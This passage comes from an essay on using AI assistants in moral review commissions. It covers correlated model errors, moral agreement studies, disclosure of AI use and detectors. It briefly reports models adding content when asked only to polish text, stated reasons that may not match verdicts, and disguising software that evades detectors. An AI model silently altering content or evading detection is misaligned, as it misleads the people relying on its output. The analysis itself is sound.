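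One mixture did have nearly unrelated errors. The average correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one that anyone can download. A panel of six leading and five small models counted as 3.8 independent judges on the general test, while the six leading models alone counted as 1.9. But the small models were right only 66 percent of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three newest models (91.5 against 93.3 percent). On the safety dataset, where the leading models were weaker, the mixed panel did better (71.3 against 68.0 percent). A commission could get more varied advice by giving some members a weaker assistant, but those members would get worse advice.

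A commission can't easily tell from the assistants' answers whether they will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. One comparison measured differences in meaning. The other measured how much compressing two responses together reduced their size, which reveals shared patterns in how the models build their text. On ten other tests, pairs of models with few shared patterns had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as pairs with many. Differences in meaning had almost no relation to shared failure. Two assistants could therefore write quite different-sounding analyses of the insect argument and still miss the same flaw. The link between shared patterns and shared failure was modest, though, and even the least similar pairs failed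 together more often than chance would predict.

The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

Models still differ on some tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models measure features of texts, such as evasive language. Newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed with each other more than their predecessors had, but they still disagreed enough to change a study's results. Reviewers who consult different models may therefore still get different answers, although the disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

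### Agreement on moral questions

None of these tasks required a moral judgement, except perhaps the choices between safer and less safe answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and AI models judged 500 short scenarios, deciding, for example, whether an excuse was reasonable or whether someone deserved a reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the human annotators.

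The formula for error consistency gives a rough idea of what the 91 percent agreement means. Each model matched the human majority on about 89 percent of scenarios. If that majority counts as the right answer, two independent models would both be right or both be wrong about 80 percent of the time, so 91 percent agreement gives an error consistency of about 0.56. That is as high as the correlation on the general test, but the human majority is a weaker standard for the right answer. Only three people judged each scenario, and where most of them held an unusual view, all three models could count as wrong for giving the more common answer.

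Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models, three from American companies and two from Chinese ones. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, but this is not very informative because Madur chose them for the models' disagreement. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, which implies that one model dissented on about 15 of them and the models split three to two on about 6.

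The scenarios the models disagreed on included pushing someone off a footbridge to save others, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, editing the genes of embryos and using autonomous weapons. Philosophers also dispute these cases, so assistants from different makers may disagree most on the questions where a commission most needs a second opinion. The models may have agreed on the easier scenarios simply because they learned the standard answer from the same textbooks.

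More reasoning might reduce this variety. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning modes, the number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, though this increase may be due to chance. The correlation between the errors of Kohli's judges also rose, from 0.39 to 0.46, when the judges reasoned step by step.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found more difference between companies' models by asking how wrong an act was instead of whether it was wrong. Models from six companies rated the acts in 116 short descriptions from 0 to 4. Most of the acts violated one of six values that some psychologists call moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Models from the same company tended to weigh these values similarly, and the companies differed from one another. OpenAI's models were especially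 lenient about disloyalty, for example, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American public.

Kirgis also reports that these differences grow as models improve, but the detailed results mainly show models moving further from the public. Larger and newer models from nearly every company gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Because the models shifted in the same direction, they may not have become more different from one another. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

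The two kinds of study are compatible, because a yes-or-no verdict hides differences of degree. Two assistants might both support quick killing for farmed insects, one because it considers slow killing a grave wrong and the other because it considers it a minor wrong that is cheap to prevent. They would agree until the cost of new equipment rose. A commission would learn more about their differences by asking how high a cost the reform could justify than by asking only whether to support it.

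### The same verdict for different reasons

Assistants can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. One might support the insect law because crickets may feel pain, and another because the government has promised to treat all farmed animals alike. If the evidence on crickets turns out to be weak, the second argument still stands. But if both assistants rely on the same honeybee studies, a mistake in those studies undermines both arguments. Verdicts determine whether a proposal passes, but reasons matter more for review because reviewers need to know whether the argument works and how many separate grounds support the proposal.

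The models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* agreed on reasons as well as verdicts. For two kinds of scenario, annotators could choose several of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Overlap is the number of principles that two annotators both chose, divided by the number that either chose. For questions about what someone deserved, annotators picked one reason, and the figure is how often two annotators picked the same one. The last column covers the three leading models and some smaller ones.

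| Kind of scenario | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What someone deserves (same reason) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In this study, the models' reasons differed much more from people's reasons than from one another's. Three assistants would therefore have given a commission a narrower range of reasons than three people would.

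One scenario shows what such models might all overlook. A driver at a cash toll booth says he doesn't have to pay because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but most of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. The models were responding to the theft, which is bad but doesn't affect whether he owes the toll. In the insect case, several assistants might similarly focus on the cruelty of slow killing and overlook the question at issue, whether a modest chance of pain creates a duty to legislate.

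The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did in the cases about duties and excuses. If the government had encouraged cricket farmers to invest by promising them not to change the rules for ten years, assistants from three makers might all give that promise too little weight.

This evidence is limited because the annotators shared a broadly Central European background and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Asking each assistant to name its moral theory would not settle what did. When Madur switched on reasoning, the five models' named theories changed in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, but their verdicts changed in only 1 to 9 percent. For some models, the named theory also matched the displayed reasoning poorly, though these comparisons were incomplete.

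### How often independent advisers should disagree

A commission that does consult several assistants should expect them to disagree. Sasahara and colleagues give a formula for how often independent advisers will split, with at least two on each side. If there are K advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, then

chance of a split = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

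The chance of a split is one minus the chance that at most one assistant is right and minus the chance that at most one is wrong. Five assistants that are each right 80 percent of the time should split on 26 percent of questions, and five that are each right 70 percent of the time on 44 percent. Even twenty assistants that are each right 90 percent of the time will split on about 61 percent of questions, although their majority is almost never wrong. Members would therefore be mistaken to lose confidence in their assistants at the first disagreement.

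Too little disagreement is the more worrying sign. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy on every pair would have been unanimous on about 30. Some pairs were easier than others, which also produces unanimity, so Kohli tested whether difficulty explained the judges' similarity. Shuffling each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the correlation.

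The same test is hard to apply to moral arguments. The five models in Madur's study were unanimous on 79 percent of scenarios, but five independent models would be unanimous about as often if each gave the standard answer about 95 percent of the time. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the models were independent. Sasahara and colleagues limit their calculation to questions with a correct answer and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. An institution could instead give the same set of past arguments to assistants and to people working without AI. If the people often disagree where the assistants are unanimous, the assistants are probably leaving out something that divides people, though what divides them might only be a common human mistake.

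### Assistants that object

A commission could tell one assistant to argue against the proposal instead of looking for assistants that happen to disagree. Members would then hear a case against the insect law even if every assistant favoured it by default. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment in which one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform to the others, while wider disagreement confused them. This somewhat supports using a single objector, but conforming less helps only when the majority is wrong.

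Members would have to know that the assistant had been told to object, because it will then do so whether the argument is good or bad. Only the content of its objections can count as evidence. It might point out that the behavioural studies used honeybees, which a member could check, or it might produce five weak objections that sound strong.

If the objector runs on the same model as the other assistants, the instruction to object may bring out points that they left unsaid, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In Kohli's study, rewording the question and reversing the order of the answers left the effective number almost unchanged, at about 2.2. Those changes were much milder than an instruction to object, and Kohli acknowledges that giving models different personas might reduce the correlation. A direct test would count the planted flaws that an objector finds and an ordinary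 assistant misses.

### Models from different traditions

A more ambitious proposal is to train assistants on different moral traditions, such as Buddhist, Kantian and utilitarian thought. Kirgis found differences between companies' models, which makes it plausible that training can affect how a model weighs values, but Kirgis could not identify their cause. Lyu and colleagues found that rule-based and consequence-based models influenced people in different directions, but did not test whether the two would miss different flaws in an argument.

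Extra training does not necessarily make models' errors much less alike. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on a judging task, the models' average error correlation fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was not meant to give the models different outlooks, so this result is weak evidence about moral traditions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* included two models adapted to Slovene, but it tested them only in English and cautioned against reading the results as a cultural comparison.

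Even successful training would solve only part of the problem. A Buddhist assistant and a utilitarian one might disagree about what people owe to insects and still misread the honeybee evidence in the same way, particularly if both started as the same model. Different traditions would probably help most in deciding how much a modest chance of pain should matter, which outside tests can't settle.

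### Human critics

A person who works without AI probably shares fewer of an assistant's mistakes than another assistant does. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators counted as four to six independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate is somewhat generous to people, because Kohli drew each human answer separately from a pooled set and so could not detect groups of annotators with the same habits. Kohli leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would do better.

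For the insect commission, a critic could be a specialist in insect nervous systems whom the government pays to look for the argument's weakest point. She costs more than another assistant and may take weeks instead of minutes. She also becomes a shared source if all nine members rely on her report. But she is less likely than an assistant to overlook the same things as the author model, provided she does not ask an assistant for ideas. If the government could afford two critics, it would do better to choose people with different training, such as an insect physiologist and a farm economist, and have each finish her report before reading the other's.

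## Disclosing the use of AI

Even if a commission bans AI or hires human critics, AI assistants may still influence some of its members' verdicts. The government can ask each member to disclose which AI system she used, at what stage and for what purpose. This information can help the government decide how much weight to give her verdict, but disclosing it does not make her vote more independent. If the assistant led her to overlook a weakness in the evidence on crickets, disclosing that she used it does not correct the mistake.

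### What to disclose

A bare statement that "AI was used" is nearly useless for judging whether a review was independent, because it is equally true of a member who used AI to correct her spelling and one who adopted the author model's verdict. KMUW reported that Kansas Representative Sean Willcott told a committee he had used AI to help write some of his remarks about AI. His colleagues could not tell from this which system he had used, or whether it had supplied his points or only the wording.

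A commission member's disclosure should cover five things:

- the system and its version, since an update can change the advice a system gives;
- the stage at which she used it, such as before reading the argument or after reaching a view;
- the task, such as summarising, finding objections, recommending a verdict or correcting grammar;
- whether it was also the author model, or a close relative of it;
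- whether her verdict changed afterwards, and why.

This takes only a few sentences. In the following example, the member and the assistant, Marlow, are invented.

> I read the whole argument on 3 March and wrote down a vote against it, mainly because of the cost to small farms. On 5 March I asked Marlow 4.2 for the best replies to my objection. The sponsor says Marlow 4.1 wrote the argument. One reply persuaded me that farms could share the new equipment, and I changed my vote to yes. I have not checked the cost figures in that reply. I wrote this opinion without AI.

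The government now knows that this member objected on her own, then dropped her objection because of unchecked figures from a model closely related to the author model. It could ask a farm economist to check the figures before relying on her vote.

A member can fill in the fourth item only if the argument's sponsor has said which system wrote it, so disclosure has to start with the sponsor. The chair should also ask what the members read, to catch AI-assisted briefings by colleagues. This would matter a great deal in Congress, where staff do most of the work and a member who relies on AI-assisted material might have no AI use of their own to declare. In The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), an aide describes how his subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions.

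### Reading a seven-to-two vote

Suppose the commission backs the insect proposal by seven votes to two. If all nine members judged alone, as in case A, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by 7/3, and each no vote multiplies them by 3/7. The two no votes cancel two of the yes votes, and the remaining five multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69.

Now suppose that five members who voted yes declare that they consulted the author model. If they followed it half the time, as in case C, each of their votes multiplies the odds by only 17/13. The other four members split two to two, so their votes cancel out. The nine votes together favour the proposal by (17/13)⁵, or about 4 to 1. A government that had thought the proposal equally likely to be right or wrong should now be 79 percent sure that it is right. Without the disclosures, it would have been 99 percent sure.

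If the five had said only that they used AI, the government could not have made this correction. The table shows what the same vote would be worth under four possible meanings of that statement. In each case, the other four members judged alone.

| What the five yes voters did | Odds in favour of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Used AI only to correct their grammar | 69 to 1 |
| Shared another assistant, right 70% of the time, and followed it half the time | 9 to 1 |
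| Consulted the author model and followed it half the time | 4 to 1 |
| Consulted the author model and always followed it | 1 to 1 |

The first row assumes that correcting grammar leaves a member's judgement alone.

Knowing whether a reviewer changed her mind can matter even more than knowing which system she used. If all five had sealed a yes vote before they opened the author model, those votes would count in full and the odds would return to 69 to 1. If three of the five had sealed a no vote, the first votes would have been five to four against the proposal, and the odds would be 7 to 3 against it.

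A member cannot disclose how often she followed the assistant, because she cannot know what she would have decided without it. The 4 to 1 figure is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that each member followed it half the time. If the five followed it on a quarter of their votes, the result would favour the proposal by about 12 to 1.

Undisclosed use of AI also distorts the calculation. If the other two yes voters had also consulted the author model without disclosing it, the vote would be worth about 1.2 to 1, but the government would still read it as 4 to 1. The two no votes count in full whether or not those members consulted the model, as in case C.

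### What the rules require

The US Congress's rules on AI mostly protect data. According to the Post, House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' information, make deepfakes, use AI for personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation. Staff may use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* adds details from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising Congress and has reviewed both chambers' guidelines. A House policy of September 2024 generally limits AI to internal work that involves neither sensitive information nor major decisions. A manager must approve its use for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. A strict reading of the limit on major decisions might rule out asking a chatbot how to vote on an insect bill.

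In March 2026, the Senate's sergeant at arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers, cleared Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for official work. The memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, says Copilot can help with summarising information, preparing briefing material, and research and analysis. Such uses can shape a moral verdict without anyone noticing. The Senate tells staff not to enter personally identifiable information, but it has not published its rules. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported in September that the sergeant at arms had still not authorised AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. None of the rules in these reports requires an office to tell colleagues or the public that it used AI.

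Most of the staffers who spoke to the Post did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide, whose office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, called the situation a "free-for-all". Staff can in theory lose their jobs for breaking House rules, but nobody the Post asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Some offices go further than the rules require. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to streamline their work but not to produce speeches or public remarks, and her office makes unannounced checks.

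The best-known disclosure of AI use in Congress was accidental. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its summary opened with a garbled fragment, a time of day and a line showing that Claude had responded, all of which a staffer had pasted in with the chatbot's answer. Luna was unconcerned and said that most staff use AI, and the Post found that her office had broken no House rule. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, she said that her staff had used Claude for the summary but not for the amendment, and the office reportedly corrected the text later. The slip showed which system the office had used and for what task, which is more than Willcott told his committee. But colleagues who had only the summary would also have needed to know whether anybody had checked it against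 the amendment, and the slip did not show that.

Kansas has no guidelines or restrictions on how its legislators use chatbots, so Willcott did not have to disclose anything. A draft staff policy at California's Fair Political Practices Commission comes closer to what a moral review panel would need. Under the draft, staff must tell their supervisor when they use generative AI to complete their work, and should keep records that show how they got the result. In research ethics, the board that Thomas Harter chairs asks applicants whether they used AI, but that question does not cover the reviewers.

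### Why people keep quiet

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed that they had relied on AI consistently lost some of the participants' trust. The loss was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology. Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when AI has done part of it. Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. A reviewer who expects to be found out therefore does better to disclose it first, but one who doesn't expect this has a reason to say nothing.

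The journal article behind that summary, *The transparency dilemma* (2025), reports that the penalty remains whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary and however it is worded, so a government probably could not avoid it by making everyone disclose. Some loss of trust is reasonable on the insect commission, because a yes from someone who consulted the author model is weaker evidence. The same loss would be unfair to a member who only used AI to correct her grammar, and fear of it could keep her from disclosing that.

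More detailed disclosures may reduce trust more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, but both kinds made readers check sources more. The government should welcome that extra checking. But a member worried about her reputation would prefer to write one line, which tells the government much less. The result is only weak evidence about official opinions, because the experiment had few participants and used news articles.

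Concealing the use of AI is common in ordinary workplaces. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The questions about work went only to the more than 32,000 who had jobs (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Of these employees, 57 percent admitted that they had hidden their use of AI or presented AI-generated content as their own, and 56 percent had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, like the congressional staff who did not know their own rules. Government employees used AI less than most, but careless or inappropriate use did not differ between industries once the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI.

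Rules on AI use did not always prevent misuse. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67 percent had uploaded sensitive or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures don't show that bans make misuse worse, though, because an organisation may ban AI after staff have misused it, and only 6 percent of employees reported a ban. In Kim and colleagues' survey of ICML reviewers, more than a fifth of those under the conference's ban admitted using a model.

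Commission members who had to sign a declaration that they worked alone would probably be more honest than the 57 percent figure suggests, because most people who leave AI out of a routine email have signed no such declaration. But members who want the insect law to pass would have another motive to stay silent, since disclosing that they consulted the author model would reduce the weight of a yes from 7:3 to 17:13.

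The clerk could reduce the burden on individual members by collecting the disclosures and publishing only totals, for example, that five of the seven members who voted yes consulted the author model. The government needs only these totals for the 4 to 1 estimate. But a cricket farmer who wanted to know why a particular member supported the law would learn less, and the commission would lose some accountability, which is one reason for having human reviewers.

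### Whether a label weakens an argument

Knowing that an opinion came from an AI system may not make a government harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of disclosure on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

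The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet the messages with that label were about as persuasive as the others. The estimated difference was 0.1 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and −1.0 points compared with the human label, and both could be due to chance. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the effect by about 3 points relative to the human label.

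The study dates from 2024. It used little-known policies on which few people had firm views, and it described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that factual, logical messages like the ones they tested may be persuasive whatever the source. A more personal or emotional appeal might be less persuasive with an AI label.

Readers who ignore such a label are not necessarily making a mistake unless they count one argument several times. If five members submit the same argument from the author model, the government still has to work out from five labelled opinions that it has received only one argument. Drawing attention to a shared source helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants correct for it, so the chair could report the votes of the five members who consulted the author model separately from those of the four who did not.

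If both sets of findings carry over to moral review, ministers could react in the wrong way to an honest disclosure. They might think less of the member who made it but be just as impressed by the reasons the assistant wrote for her.

### Checking what members declare

Software that detects AI-written text can't check most of what a disclosure contains, although Schilke and Reimann suggest that it could help to enforce a mandatory disclosure policy. A commission might also be tempted to rely on instinct. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota who uses AI for almost everything, told the Post that she has begun to recognise colleagues' AI-written speeches by ear.

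Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 scientific peer reviews. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and had language models write new reviews, expand a human reviewer's main points or polish the originals. The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did well on reviews written entirely by AI or entirely by humans. Pangram flagged 98.3 percent of the AI-written reviews and none of the human ones as AI-written, while GPTZero flagged 95.8 percent and 1 percent.

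The problem was human reviews in which the models had polished only the language. Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of these as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 3.4 percent. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3 percent error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. Even on a commission of nine, if all members truthfully declared that they had used AI only for polishing, and the same error rate applied to each opinion separately, the chance that the software would contradict at least one of them would be about one in four.

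A detector also can't identify whose judgement an opinion contains. When a model expanded a human reviewer's own points into a full review, Pangram labelled 92.6 percent of the results as AI-written. A commission member who wrote up the author model's objections herself would probably pass as human, though her vote would be less independent than that reviewer's. Software that disguises AI text cut the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled as such from 100 to 44.6 percent. When Saha and colleagues ran polished human reviews through it, GPTZero labelled 65.6 percent of them as AI-written, so an honest reviewer who used it to avoid a false accusation would have made one far more likely.

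Even a sincere declaration can be wrong. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes add new content when asked only to polish a text, particularly if they also have the paper under review, are not told to preserve the content or are allowed to write more. A member who gave the assistant both her draft and the insect argument might get back an extra objection, approve it without noticing and declare that she had used AI only for grammar. She could reduce this risk by giving the assistant only her draft and comparing the two versions before she signs.

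Detectors may be useful for checking a member's declaration that she used no AI, since Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews. Its error rate on new writing may be higher, because the detectors' makers could have trained them on those reviews, which are old. Pangram also classified 74.7 percent of the AI-polished reviews as human, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that the member used no AI. A flag could justify asking her about her opinion, but not punishing her.

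Saved conversations would be a better check. The commission could give its members accounts on an assistant that saves every exchange, much as the FPPC's draft tells staff to keep records. The clerk could then compare the saved conversations with the members' disclosures. The conversations would show which questions a member asked and whether the assistant had given her a verdict, but they would not include anything she asked on her own phone. Members might also ask fewer naive questions if they knew someone would read them, and a member who has never studied insect nervous systems needs to ask many.
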